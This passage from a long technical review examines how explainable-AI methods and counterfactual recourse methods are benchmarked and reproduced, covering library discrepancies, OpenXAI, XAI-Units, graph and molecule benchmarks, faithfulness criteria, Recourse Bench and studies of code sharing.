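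The broad comparison by Bouyahia and Kalogeratos shows a similar risk. They describe their version of S-LIME as adjusting the kernel width for each input, whereas the original by Zhou and colleagues changes the number of copies. If the program follows the description, the score of 0.61 in the table above belongs to a different algorithm. They also ran BayLIME with a prior centered on zero to keep the comparison fair, so their results don't test the benefit of an informative prior. They published their code for all the methods, so anyone can check these points.

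Mathematical results depend less on code, since a reader can verify Mardaoui and Garreau's proofs about LIME on text without running anything. But the proofs are relevant to practice because they analyze the distance and default kernel width in LIME's public code. If that code had been private, Mardaoui and Garreau could have proved results about a version that nobody used.

### When libraries implement one method differently

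Studies that use public code for LIME may still run different versions of it. ELI5, a Python library, has its own version and warns that changing the size of the neighborhood can produce opposite explanations. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) also presents its own version, designed to be more stable. In that paper's test, it scored higher than the original program at every list length from one to ten features. A paper that reports results for "LIME" without naming the software therefore leaves some doubt about which version it tested.

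Results also differ among deterministic explainers. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) compares innsight's results with those of five other packages. Plain gradients mostly matched. For DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with many baselines, innsight's results largely matched Captum's but not those of the package shap.

Peter and colleagues found a more serious case. They trained a network to recognize right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal, from electrocardiograms. They then computed Integrated Gradients for 443 recordings with two programs, one based on Captum and the other on the library Zennit. Both used a baseline of zeros and 50 steps. The average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.14, and no recording exceeded 0.5. The average Jaccard index for the top 5% of points was 0.26, which means the programs shared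 about two fifths of their top points. In the example they show, only the Zennit version highlighted the M-shaped wave that cardiologists use to recognize the condition.

The M-shaped wave does not prove that Zennit is right, since the network may have used something else. A quick check would be to compare the sum of each program's scores with the change in output. If the two still differ with many steps, the program contains an error or explains a different output. Sarpong and Commey propose a fuller procedure for any two attributions that disagree. They first confirm that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compare baselines and the treatment of absent features, and then measure each program's approximation error against a longer run. They count a disagreement as real only if it remains after these checks. Peter and colleagues matched the baseline and the number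 of steps, which leaves the choice of output and the approximation error as possible causes.

Such conflicts may be uncommon. The other four explainers that Peter and colleagues could compare, including Occlusion and plain gradients, gave identical results in both programs. The researchers caution that five methods are too few to show how often implementations differ. Even so, an error in a popular library would spread widely because other software builds on it. BEExAI, Quantus and two of the six time-series packages in the review all use Captum's code, so agreement among them would not be independent confirmation. A bank checking an explanation would learn more from a second library with separately written code than from another program that runs Captum.

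## Public benchmarks and the methods they test

Public code lets people run an explainer, but they also need a way to check whether its explanations are right. A benchmark provides datasets, trained models and programs that score explainers on them. Its builders choose which models to include and what counts as a good explanation, and both choices affect which methods score well.

### Why the right explanation is usually unknown

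A tester must know how the model reached its output to mark an explanation as right or wrong. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that labels a photograph as a bird. If a heatmap highlights the background, nobody can tell from the picture whether the network relied on the background or the explainer is wrong.

Benchmark builders test explanation methods in two ways. Some remove or alter features and score how the model's output changes, as in the deletion and insertion tests on photographs. Others build a known answer into the data or the model.

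An answer planted in the data may not be the one the model uses. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of artificial data in which the correct label depends only on features A and B. If C and D closely follow A and B, a model can use C and D instead and still be very accurate. An explainer that correctly names C and D then gets a bad score. The paper cites this criticism against XAI-Bench, the test suite that Alkhonini and Fkih used. Planting the answer in the model, as *Pando* did with its decision trees, is safer if the model follows the planted rule.

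### OpenXAI's idea of a correct explanation

OpenXAI covers tabular data only. It has seven real datasets and an artificial one, each with a trained logistic regression and a small neural network. Its six explainers are LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, Gradient × Input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

Agarwal and colleagues note that explainability researchers already used such datasets widely, including German Credit, Adult Income and the COMPAS criminal records. They describe the six explainers as state of the art and don't say they chose them for their popularity. But all six were well known and easy to obtain. Five came from the Captum library, and LIME came from its inventors' package.

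Anyone can now compare a new explainer with these six in a few lines of code, which encourages further tests on the same data. In *Rule of Thumb*, for example, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) tested their own explainer on OpenXAI's trained models for four of the datasets. Users can add other explainers once someone has written the code for them.

The table shows results for the logistic regression on HELOC, a dataset of 9,871 applications for credit secured on a home. Higher is better in both columns.

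| Explainer | Rank correlation with the model's coefficients | Change in output when top features are altered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.076 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.045 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.291 | 0.046 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.039 |

SHAP's low score follows largely from what the benchmark counts as correct. A logistic regression multiplies each feature xᵢ by a coefficient wᵢ, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability p. The gradient for feature i is

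∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · wᵢ.

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every feature, so gradients always rank the features in the same order as the coefficients. Gradient × Input ranks them by wᵢxᵢ, which depends on the applicant. SHAP ranks them approximately the same way as Gradient × Input if absent features take the value 0.

Suppose a model has coefficients of 3 for savings and 1 for income, and an applicant's scaled values are 0.1 for savings and 0.9 for income. Savings have the larger coefficient, so raising them by one unit would change the output more. But multiplying each coefficient by its value shows that income contributed more for this applicant, 0.9 against 0.3 for savings. OpenXAI counts only the ranking by coefficient as correct.

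The usual formula for Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by the feature's distance from the baseline, but OpenXAI's settings turn this multiplication off. With the multiplication on and a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients would rank the features exactly as Gradient × Input does and score 0.291.

The test in the last column of the table adds a little random noise to the top-ranked features. The effect of such a small change depends mainly on a feature's coefficient, not its value, so the column isn't independent confirmation, even though it doesn't use the coefficients directly.

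Rawal and colleagues object that OpenXAI rewards explainers for giving everyone the same explanation. They compared two COMPAS records that differed in age and length of stay and received different predictions. LIME and Integrated Gradients gave both records the same scores, but SHAP did not. The researchers have a stake in this result because their own explainer, Rule of Thumb, behaves much like SHAP. The formula supports their objection for logistic regression, but on a neural network the gradient can differ from one record to the next.

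OpenXAI's stability test also penalizes randomized explanation methods. It makes tiny changes to the input, with a standard deviation of 0.00001, and divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input. If new random draws change an explanation by 1% and the input has changed by 0.001%, the ratio is 1,000, even though the input change didn't cause the change in the explanation. On logistic regression, Integrated Gradients averaged 1.95 on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad averaged between about 10 and 15, as did randomly assigned importance scores. SmoothGrad should hardly react to such small changes in so simple a model, so the test was probably measuring run-to-run variation.

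### XAI-Units and its handmade networks

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) borrow the idea of a unit test from software engineering, where it checks one small piece of a program. For each tabular test, they set the weights of a small neural network by hand so that it shows one known behavior, and they generate matching artificial data. They also train ordinary networks on the same data for comparison.

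Four of the behaviors are:

- **Conflicting features:** one feature cancels another. A normal temperature suggests that a patient is at low risk, for example, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever.
- **Interacting features:** one feature sets the weight of another, as when salary counts differently for young and old borrowers.
- **Meaningful zeros:** a value of 0 matters, as with a heart rate of 0.
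- **Logical AND:** the output is true only if every input is true.

The table gives the mean squared error between each explainer's scores and the expected ones on the handmade networks. Lower is better.

| Explainer | Conflict | Interaction | Meaningful zero | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 |
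| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 |
| LIME, linear surrogate | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

Input × Gradient fails when a value of zero is meaningful, such as a heart rate of 0, because it always gives that value a score of 0. In the conflict test, the two features cancel each other out, which pushes the gradients inside the network to zero, so the gradient methods assign no importance to either feature. Shapley value sampling does better because it evaluates the features in different combinations.

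Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate Shapley values, so the large gap between them on AND probably comes from sampling error or settings. The benchmark therefore tests particular implementations and settings as much as the methods. With only ten features, the exact values would have been easy to compute.

Lee and colleagues derive the expected scores by setting inputs to a reference value, usually 0, and choosing that value means deciding what counts as an absent feature. For interactions between features, the expected scores match the gradient methods' scores exactly. Shapley values divide the credit for an interaction among the features involved, which may be why Shapley value sampling has an error on interactions.

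A benchmark with known answers can also expose a fault in software. One network has inputs that add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities and should get no credit. Captum's version of DeepLIFT gave them a great deal of credit, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalization step that Captum applies when explaining probabilities, although DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended it for explaining the class scores from which the probabilities are computed. When the step was applied to the class scores instead, the error was 0.

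The text test uses a small Llama model trained to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. On the version that responds most reliably, removing one word at a time scored a perfect 1.000. Shapley value sampling scored 0.669, LIME 0.367, Kernel SHAP 0.135 and Integrated Gradients 0.040. Removing single words suits a model that depends on a single word, so the result is little evidence of how the method would perform when the response depends on several words together. Integrated Gradients may have scored poorly because its path passes through points between two words that don't correspond to any word.

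In the image test, shapes appear on textured backgrounds, and the score is the share of the attribution that falls on the shape. For a convolutional network trained on balanced images, all three gradient methods scored about 0.95. When certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds, the scores fell to about 0.5. The network had learned to use the background, so the lower scores are not evidence of worse explanations.

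### Early benchmarks for graph networks

A graph neural network takes a graph of nodes and links as input, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and passes information between neighboring nodes. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) notes that marking the correct explanation on real graphs requires experts, so researchers built artificial graphs with planted patterns, called motifs.

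The best known of these datasets came with GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues introduced in 2019. GNNExplainer searches for the part of a graph that matters most to one prediction. In the dataset BA-Shapes, 80 five-node motifs shaped like houses are attached to a random network of 300 nodes, and the model has to identify which nodes belong to a house. An explanation is counted as correct if it highlights the house.

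Later papers reused the GNNExplainer datasets. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) introduced PGExplainer, which trains one network to explain many predictions, and treated the motifs as correct explanations. It reported accuracy gains of up to 13.0% on nodes and 24.7% on whole graphs. *GCExplainer* (2021) also used the datasets, giving as its reason that subsequent research had established them as a benchmark. This is clearer evidence of entrenchment than OpenXAI provides.

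In 2021, Faber and colleagues criticized this kind of test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarizes three of their objections:

- The model may ignore the motif. A network that must tell motif A from motif B can look only for B and answer "A" by default, so no faithful explainer would highlight A.
- A trivial method may find the motif without explaining the model, for instance by picking the nearest nodes.
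- The model may be badly trained, and the explainer then gets the blame.

*GraphFramEx* confirmed the second objection. On these "inadequate but widely used" datasets, the best results came from simple techniques such as personalized PageRank, which ranks nodes by how well connected they are to a given node. PageRank does not use the model, so a good score on these datasets is weak evidence that an explainer describes the model. On more complex graphs with informative node features, gradient methods did best.

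*LogicXGNN* (2025) set out to use GLGExplainer, which builds logical rules from PGExplainer's output, as a baseline. GLGExplainer's public code included stored PGExplainer explanations but not the program that generated them, so it could not run on new datasets. The researchers added PGExplainer's official code, tuned it themselves, and found that the quality of both explainers' results depended heavily on the settings and the random seed.

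*GNNX-BENCH* (2023) retrained graph networks on only the parts of the graphs that the explainers had highlighted, and then on only the remaining parts. Accuracy stayed high in both cases. The explainers may have missed the links that mattered, or the graphs may contain redundant information.

### B-XAIC and molecules with nothing to highlight

Chemistry offers real graphs with rules that a program can check. For *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk took 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database, and defined seven yes-or-no tasks. Five are to detect boron, phosphorus, halogens, indole (a double-ring structure), and any of 480 patterns known to disturb laboratory tests. The other two are to tell whether a molecule has more than four rings and whether it has a ring of more than six atoms. A program marks the atoms responsible for each positive answer.

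Most molecules contain no boron, so an explanation should not single out any atom in them. Earlier molecular benchmarks did not test cases like this, where the pattern is absent. Proszewska and colleagues score them separately, giving an explainer 1 if no atom's score is an outlier and 0 otherwise. If the pattern is present, the explainer's score is the probability that it ranks a relevant atom above an irrelevant one, so 0.5 is chance level. The table shows averages over the tasks for 8 of the 16 explainers, applied to the most accurate type of network.

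| Explainer | Type | Pattern absent | Pattern present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | Gradient | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradient | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Deconvolution | Gradient | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Shapley value sampling | General | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| GNNExplainer | For graph networks | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| SubgraphX | For graph networks | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| PGMExplainer | For graph networks | 0.98 | 0.76 |
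| FastDnX | Surrogate | 0.12 | 0.69 |

Gradient methods find the pattern best but often highlight atoms when it is absent. PGExplainer, which scores only bonds, is an extreme case, with the best score for finding relevant bonds (0.72) but a score of just 0.02 when the pattern was absent.

Averaging the two columns would be misleading. An explainer that gave every atom the same score would explain nothing, yet it would get 1 when the pattern is absent and 0.5 when it is present. Its average of 0.75 would beat 11 of the 14 explainers that score atoms. Proszewska and colleagues therefore treat the two scores as their main results.

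Replacing the relevant atoms with carbon tested whether the networks use the planted rules. The networks' F1 score fell from 99.8% to 0 for boron and from 99.3% to 8.6% for indole, but only from 94.0% to 39.6% for the 480 patterns. Some explanations that seem wrong on that last task may therefore correctly describe a network that uses other clues.

A gradient can be correct and still score low on molecules without the pattern, because it measures how much changing each atom affects the output, and some atoms may really have more effect than others. OpenXAI gives full marks for this sensitivity, while B-XAIC deducts points for it.

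### Which explainers can enter

The builders' choice of models and data excludes some explainers before anyone runs a test.

| Benchmark | Data | Models | Explainers compared | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenXAI | Tables | Logistic regression, neural networks | LIME, SHAP, four gradient methods | Tree models, images, text |
| XAI-Units | Artificial tables, images and text | Neural networks | LIME, Shapley estimators, gradient methods, DeepLIFT, word removal | Tree models, real tables |
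| B-XAIC | Molecules | Graph neural networks | 16, including gradient, graph-specific and surrogate methods | Other data, numerical predictions |

None of the three benchmarks includes a tree model, so none can test Tree SHAP, and a bank that uses boosted trees learns little from their rankings. Gradient methods can run on every model in the table. *BEExAI* includes both neural networks and trees. On a dataset of diamond prices, it reports faithfulness scores for six explainers on a neural network, from 0.302 for plain gradients to 0.884 for Shapley value sampling. For XGBoost, the entries for the three methods that need a network's internals are blank. The other three, LIME and two Shapley estimators, all scored about 0.11.

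Supplying only neural networks guarantees gradient methods a place, but not a good one, as the result for Integrated Gradients on text shows.

All three benchmarks also require a score for each feature, atom or bond. A rule such as "refuse if income is below 30,000 and the applicant is under 40" has no such scores, and neither does a counterfactual in which the applicant earns 40,000. Scoring each feature in the rule as 1 and the rest as 0 would discard the thresholds, which are the most useful part. Counterfactual methods therefore need their own benchmarks, such as Recourse Bench.

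### Why public data do not settle a ranking

Two teams can use the same data, model and explainers and still rank the explainers differently, because they measure different things. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups. The measures cover seven goals, including faithfulness, simplicity, speed and plausibility to people. A good score for one goal does not imply a good score for another.

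*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of three established faithfulness criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output, and R the set of features the explanation names.

- **Sufficiency** is s(x) minus the score when only R remains. Lower is better.
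- **Comprehensiveness** is s(x) minus the score when R is removed. Higher is better.
- **Infidelity** applies to numerical attributions. It is the average squared difference between the change in the score that the attribution predicts and the change that occurs, over many altered inputs. Lower is better.

Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant a 0.9 probability of refusal, and would give 0.2 with no information about the applicant. A missed payment alone raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5. Low income and a large loan together raise it from 0.2 to 0.8, but neither has any effect without the other, whether or not the applicant missed a payment. One explanation is the missed payment, and another is the large loan.

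| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency | Score without this feature | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.5 | **0.4** | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Large loan | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | **0.4** |

The missed payment scores higher on sufficiency because it raises the risk of refusal more by itself, but the large loan scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing it would lower that risk more. Both calculations are correct, and more data would not change the result.

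Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice of criterion. They consider the notice of reasons that US lenders must send to refused applicants, and examine a US bank's proposal to choose those reasons by their average Shapley contribution. They conclude that the legal setting supports some parts of the procedure but does not settle others. An applicant who wants to know what to change has reason to prefer comprehensiveness.

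Users of benchmarks without planted answers also have to decide which scores matter. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such benchmark for graph explainers, which avoids the objections to motifs and scores the links and the node features separately. According to *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026), measures based on a model's raw output scores become unreliable when comparing models, because the models' output scales and decision boundaries differ.

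### When the data cannot be public

Hospitals cannot simply publish patient records, because privacy law protects them and a few unusual details can identify a person even after the name is removed. Benchmarks therefore rely on the few medical datasets that are already public. OpenXAI includes a diabetes dataset with 768 people and 8 features, and a heart disease dataset with 3,658 people and 15 features. The kidney records used to test Tree SHAP have 333 features, so a method's results on the 8-feature diabetes data are a poor guide to its results on records like these.

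Controlled access is a partial remedy. UK Biobank, which supplied the brain scans that Siegel and colleagues used, lets researchers apply for its data and sets conditions on their use. Other teams can then repeat a study, but fewer are likely to try because approval takes time and may cost money. A hospital could also keep its records private, run other people's explainers on them and publish only the scores. Public code matters more in that case, because outsiders cannot work out missing details by experimenting with the data.

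Synthetic patient records are easier to share than real ones. A program learns the statistical patterns in real records and generates artificial records with similar patterns. These may omit rare conditions or unusual combinations of features, and they can reveal real people if they copy the originals too closely. A model trained on synthetic records may also rely on different features from the hospital's own model, so an explainer that works on one model may fail on the other.

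Tests like those in XAI-Units need no patient data, and anyone can repeat them. They can reveal that Input × Gradient assigns no importance to a heart rate of 0. A hospital still has to test the explainer on its own model and records, because these tests can't show how often such cases arise there.

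## Reproducing 27 recourse methods with and without the original code and data

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant who earns 34,000 and owes 12,000. A recourse method, which looks for a counterfactual that she can act on, might find that the bank would lend to her if she earned 40,000 or reduced her debts to 5,000. The usual measures of recourse are validity (whether the model approves the new application), distance (how large the changes are) and sparsity (how few features change). Many newer methods also look for changes that will still work after the bank retrains its model, since the applicant may need a year to pay down her debts.

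Recourse Bench, released in June 2026, runs 27 recourse methods on the same datasets and models. Its builders also checked whether each method still gives its published results. Some methods came with code and data and others with neither, so the checks give some evidence of how much releasing them helps others reproduce the results.

### Levels of release

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) sorts papers into four levels by what outsiders can obtain. Recourse Bench also has four levels, three of which contain methods.

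| What outsiders can use | Gundersen and colleagues | Recourse Bench | Recourse methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, code and data | R4 Experiment | Reproducible | 18 |
| Paper and data | R3 Data | Robust | 2 |
| Paper and code | R2 Code | No method listed | 0 |
| Paper only | R1 Description | Generalizable | 7 |

The labels in the third column match terms defined in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020). Under those definitions, a result is reproducible if it holds with the same data and the same analysis, robust if it holds with the same data and a new analysis, and generalizable if it holds when both are new. In Recourse Bench, the labels describe only what the builders had to work with, so "generalizable" means that they had to do without the original code, the original data or both.

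Of the seven methods in that group, four (Wachter, FACE, REVISE and CRUDS) had no original code or data available, and a fifth, Feature Tweak, relied on a company's private data. The last two, ClaPROAR and Gravitational, come from *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, whose repository contains all of the paper's code, notebooks, data and results. The code is in Julia, and the builders of Recourse Bench, who work in Python, list it as incompatible, but someone who programs in Julia would put both methods in the top group.

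### How the builders compared results

For each method, the builders extracted the paper's main claims and marked them as verified, partially verified or unverified. Mathematical proofs stayed unverified, because running a program cannot confirm them. Where a paper gave exact numbers, the builders compared these with their own, and a number passed if

|reproduced − published| / |published| ≤ 0.15.

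They also report a corrected coefficient of variation, which shows the size of a disagreement instead of a yes or no. The ordinary coefficient is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It has no units, so it allows comparisons between studies that measure different things. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, points out that it makes results look too consistent when there are only two to four measurements, and corrects it for the number of measurements n:

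CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) · s / |m|,

where s is the standard deviation and m is the mean. Here n is 2, one published number and one reproduced number.

The APAS paper, for example, gives a sparsity score of 0.093 on a credit dataset, while the builders obtained 0.068. The difference is 27% of the published value, so the result counts as a failed reproduction. The two scores have a mean of 0.0805 and a standard deviation of 0.0177, which gives a CV* of 1.125 × 0.0177 / 0.0805, or 0.247. Belz also divides the standard deviation by a second correction factor, about 0.80 for two measurements, which would raise the CV* to 0.31. Recourse Bench reports 0.247, so its builders evidently left that factor out, and their CV* figures are not directly comparable with those of studies that follow Belz in full.

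Without the second factor, CV* cannot exceed 1.59 for two numbers of the same sign, and it reaches that value when one of them is zero. The largest CV* for the method TReX is 10.2, so the published and reproduced numbers must have had opposite signs. Both numbers measure how unusual the suggested applications are. A different sign convention in the software may explain the disagreement, but the coefficient alone is not enough to confirm this.

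A tolerance of 15% is also stricter for some quantities than for others. A published accuracy of 90% passes if the reproduction reaches 77%, while a cost of 0.010 fails if the reproduction gives 0.012. If the published number is zero, any other result fails. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) account for noise in their reproductions of social-science papers by checking whether a new coefficient lies within 1.96 standard errors of the published one. Many recourse papers could support such a test only if they reported the standard error of each average.

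### Results for the 15 methods with numbers to compare

The builders describe each method separately. The totals below are ours, counted from those descriptions.

| Method | Original materials | Numbers within 15% | Share | Main disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFVAE | Code and data | 32 of 32 | 100% | None |
| APAS | Code and data | 57 of 58 | 98% | One sparsity score |
| ProPlace | Code and data | 18 of 20 | 90% | Distance on two datasets |
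| Argumentative Ensembling | Code and data | 170 of 198 | 86% | Simplicity of large ensembles on COMPAS |
| EMC-COLS | Code and data | 59 of 70 | 84% | A few outlying scores |
| CVAS | Code and data | 13 of 18 | 72% | Standard deviations |
| PROBE | Code and data | 26 of 36 | 72% | Costs on neural networks, standard deviations |
| CEMSP | Code and data | 10 of 14 | 71% | Diversity, number of suggestions |
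| TReX | Code and data | 16 of 24 | 67% | How unusual the suggestions are |
| CLUE | Code and data | 2 of 4 | 50% | One of two kinds of uncertainty |
| ROAR | Code and data | 36 of 72 | 50% | Cost |
| SNS | Data only | 17 of 36 | 47% | Numbers published as zero |
| Diverse Dist. | Code and data | 57 of 132 | 43% | Distances, running times |
| CFRL | Data only | 3 of 7 | 43% | Sparsity, resemblance to real data |
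| Growing Spheres | Code and data | 1 of 4 | 25% | Sparsity |

For the 13 methods with code and data, 497 of 682 numbers passed, or 73%. For the two methods with data only, 20 of 43 passed, or 47%. Argumentative Ensembling and Diverse Dist. account for almost half of the 682 numbers, but the gap is about the same when every method counts equally, with averages of 70% and 45%.

The gap is still based on only two methods without code. The 43 numbers are not independent tests, because one wrong setting can spoil many of them. If we picked two of the 15 methods at random, their average share would be this low about 7% of the time. Some of the SNS failures also result from the 15% rule, because the published numbers were zero. The comparison is therefore consistent with the view that code helps, but it is weak evidence on its own.

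Reproducibility varies much more within the group with code and data than between the groups. CFVAE's 32 numbers were usually within 1% of the published ones. Diverse Dist. is in the same group, but 75 of its 132 numbers failed to reproduce. It reliably found valid recourse, but distances and running times varied with the optimizer's settings. Running times also depend on the computer, so a mismatch in them is weak evidence of an error in the paper.

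The builders marked every claim about results as verified for only three methods: CFVAE, APAS and ProPlace. All three have code and data.

### Twelve methods without a comparison

Five methods have no count of matching numbers, even though their code and data are public. The paper on RBR shows its results as curves, so the builders could only confirm that their own curves have similar trends. Their records contain no exact published values for C-CHVAE or DiCE. CoGS ran so slowly that they tried it on a single dataset with very few applicants. For LARR, they confirmed that the method behaves as expected at both ends of its main setting, one favoring robustness to a changed model and the other consistency with a predicted one.

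The builders reproduced no original table of results for any of the seven methods in the lowest group, but wrote small tests of the basic idea, mostly on artificial data. Their version of Feature Tweak, which looks for changes that alter the output of a tree ensemble, reversed all three refusals in its test without altering a feature that the applicant could not change. REVISE searches a compressed representation of the data, which is meant to make the applications it suggests realistic. In its test, the suggestion stayed exactly on the pattern of the artificial data, while an ordinary search ended 0.34 away.

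For the method by Wachter, the test compared two ways of measuring distance. Both changed the decision, but the one that penalizes difficult changes moved the hard-to-change feature by only 0.003, compared with 0.238 for the other. These tests show that the ideas can work in simple cases, but not whether the published results were right, and they were much easier to pass than a comparison with 132 numbers. The seven methods should count as neither successes nor failures in the totals.

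### Why the same code can give different numbers

A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but not what the program uses them for. Suppose a seed produces 0.37 and then 0.95. One program uses 0.37 to choose where the search for recourse starts and 0.95 to choose which applicant comes first. Another does these two steps in the opposite order, so it uses 0.95 to choose where the search starts. Both programs have the same seed and follow the same description, yet they may suggest different changes. Recourse Bench lists this among the reasons why exact reproduction can fail even when the original code is available, because moving a method into a new framework can change the order in which its parts run.

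PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for a widely used neural network library, warns that results can also differ between software releases, between platforms, and between ordinary processors and graphics processors (GPUs), even with identical seeds. One reason is the rounding described earlier for language models. The library has a mode that allows only deterministic operations, but it is often slower and stops with an error if an operation has no deterministic version.

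Adding values at indexed positions on a GPU is such an operation. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), it was the only source of variation when researchers trained the same small graph network 1,000 times. All 1,000 networks ended up with different weights, although their losses were similar.

Making every operation deterministic helps only on the same type of machine. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a program that gave the same result every time it ran on one GPU, and a different but repeatable result on another. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), models trained on different types of GPU can have similar overall accuracy but give very different predictions. This is a particular problem for recourse, which depends on the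 exact point where a refusal becomes an approval. An applicant might need to earn 40,000 under one copy of the model and 43,000 under another.

These causes probably explain only part of the disagreement in Recourse Bench. CFVAE's results show that changing the computer and software can have little effect. For Growing Spheres, the reproduced model's ability to separate good from bad outcomes came within 1% of the published value, but the largest number of features changed was off by 69%. The original and reproduced models were apparently similar, so the difference more likely comes from the search for recourse or its settings.

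The choice of people to test can also push a result past the tolerance. The builders tested many of the methods on COMPAS with four seeds, each drawing a new sample of at most 50 people. On a neural network, APAS had an average distance of 0.191 with a standard deviation of 0.047, or 25% of the average. A paper that does not identify its test cases could therefore fail the 15% test even if everything else matched. The builders call the variation between seeds minor, which is fair for validity and for most methods on the linear model, but not for every distance.

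Two of Recourse Bench's tables differ by more than a new sample could easily explain. For the linear model on COMPAS, DiCE has an average distance of 0.348 in the main results but 1.245 in the test with four seeds, where the standard deviation is 0.079. For the neural network, CFVAE produced valid recourse for 38% of people in the main results and 77% in the four-seed test, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Both gaps are more than 11 standard deviations, so a setting or the trained model probably changed between the two tests. Anyone reproducing the benchmark would need to know which one changed.

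### Highly cited AI papers with and without code

Gundersen and colleagues studied AI research in general, using the ten most cited empirical papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight of the 30 because repeating them would have required new data or special hardware. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 and did not contact the authors, because they thought the published material should be enough.

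They define an experiment as one method run on one dataset. It counts as reproduced if the new result is identical or supports the same conclusion. A paper is a success if they reproduced every experiment they completed, and a partial success if they reproduced only some.

| Outcome | Code and data (7 papers) | Data only (15 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 5 | 1 |
| Partial success | 1 | 4 |
| Failure | 1 | 5 |
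| No result | 0 | 5 |

Reproduction at least partly succeeded for 6 of the 7 papers with code and 5 of the 15 without it. If code made no difference, a gap this large in its favor would occur by chance about 3% of the time. One of the successes was the paper that introduced XGBoost.

However, a paper can count as a success on little evidence. One paper with code qualified because the team completed one of its ten experiments and the result agreed with the original. The team completed every experiment for only three papers, none of which had released code. Twelve attempts reached the 40-hour limit, and with more time, some papers without code might have been rated higher.

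Gundersen and colleagues also recorded 20 types of problem and looked at which ones were associated with failure. Problems with data had the clearest association. In five cases the dataset they found online did not match the paper's description, and in four the paper did not explain how its authors had divided the data into training and test sets. They could not reproduce any of these papers, even partly. Poorly documented or incomplete code seemed not to matter. They could not tell which version of the code the authors had used for three papers, but they reproduced all three at least partly. They conclude that how well code is documented is unimportant as long as the authors share it.

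This conclusion goes further than the data allow. Most problems with code are visible only in papers that share it, and just one of those seven papers failed, so even if bad documentation were a serious obstacle, it would be hard to detect. The finding does support the more modest advice that untidy code is better than none. Two other papers shared their code as compiled programs, which outsiders can run but not read. Both failed, and the researchers counted them as having released only data.

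### Do careful authors share more?

Authors who check their work thoroughly may be more willing to publish their code and more likely to have reproducible results. Papers with code would then be reproduced more often even if nobody ran the code. Pineau and colleagues raise a similar doubt about an earlier study by Edward Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 63.5%. He reproduced 85% of the results when the authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Their help may have made reproduction easier, but authors who knew that their results were sound may also have been more willing to reply.

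Kohler and colleagues avoid much of this problem, because all 48 of their social-science papers had public code that other researchers had already used to reproduce the results. They hid this code from AI agents, which had to write their own from the data and a description of the methods. The three best agents got the sign right for 85 to 91% of the coefficients, and the best agent also placed more than 80% within 1.96 standard errors of the original. Since the papers were the same with and without code, differences in how careful their authors were cannot explain the agents' errors. Most of the errors came from papers that left out details of the method or contradicted their own code.

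This is the best evidence here that code contains information missing from papers, but it also shows that a good description can replace much of the code. The agents may have seen some of the papers or programs during training, which would make the task easier. Economists also tend to use standard regressions, while a recourse method can involve writing a new search algorithm and training a neural network.

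Machine-learning papers are a harder test. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers presented at a major conference in 2025. The table shows the most successful agent at each level of release.

| What the authors released | Results reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
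| Code and data | 27% |
| Data only | 15% |

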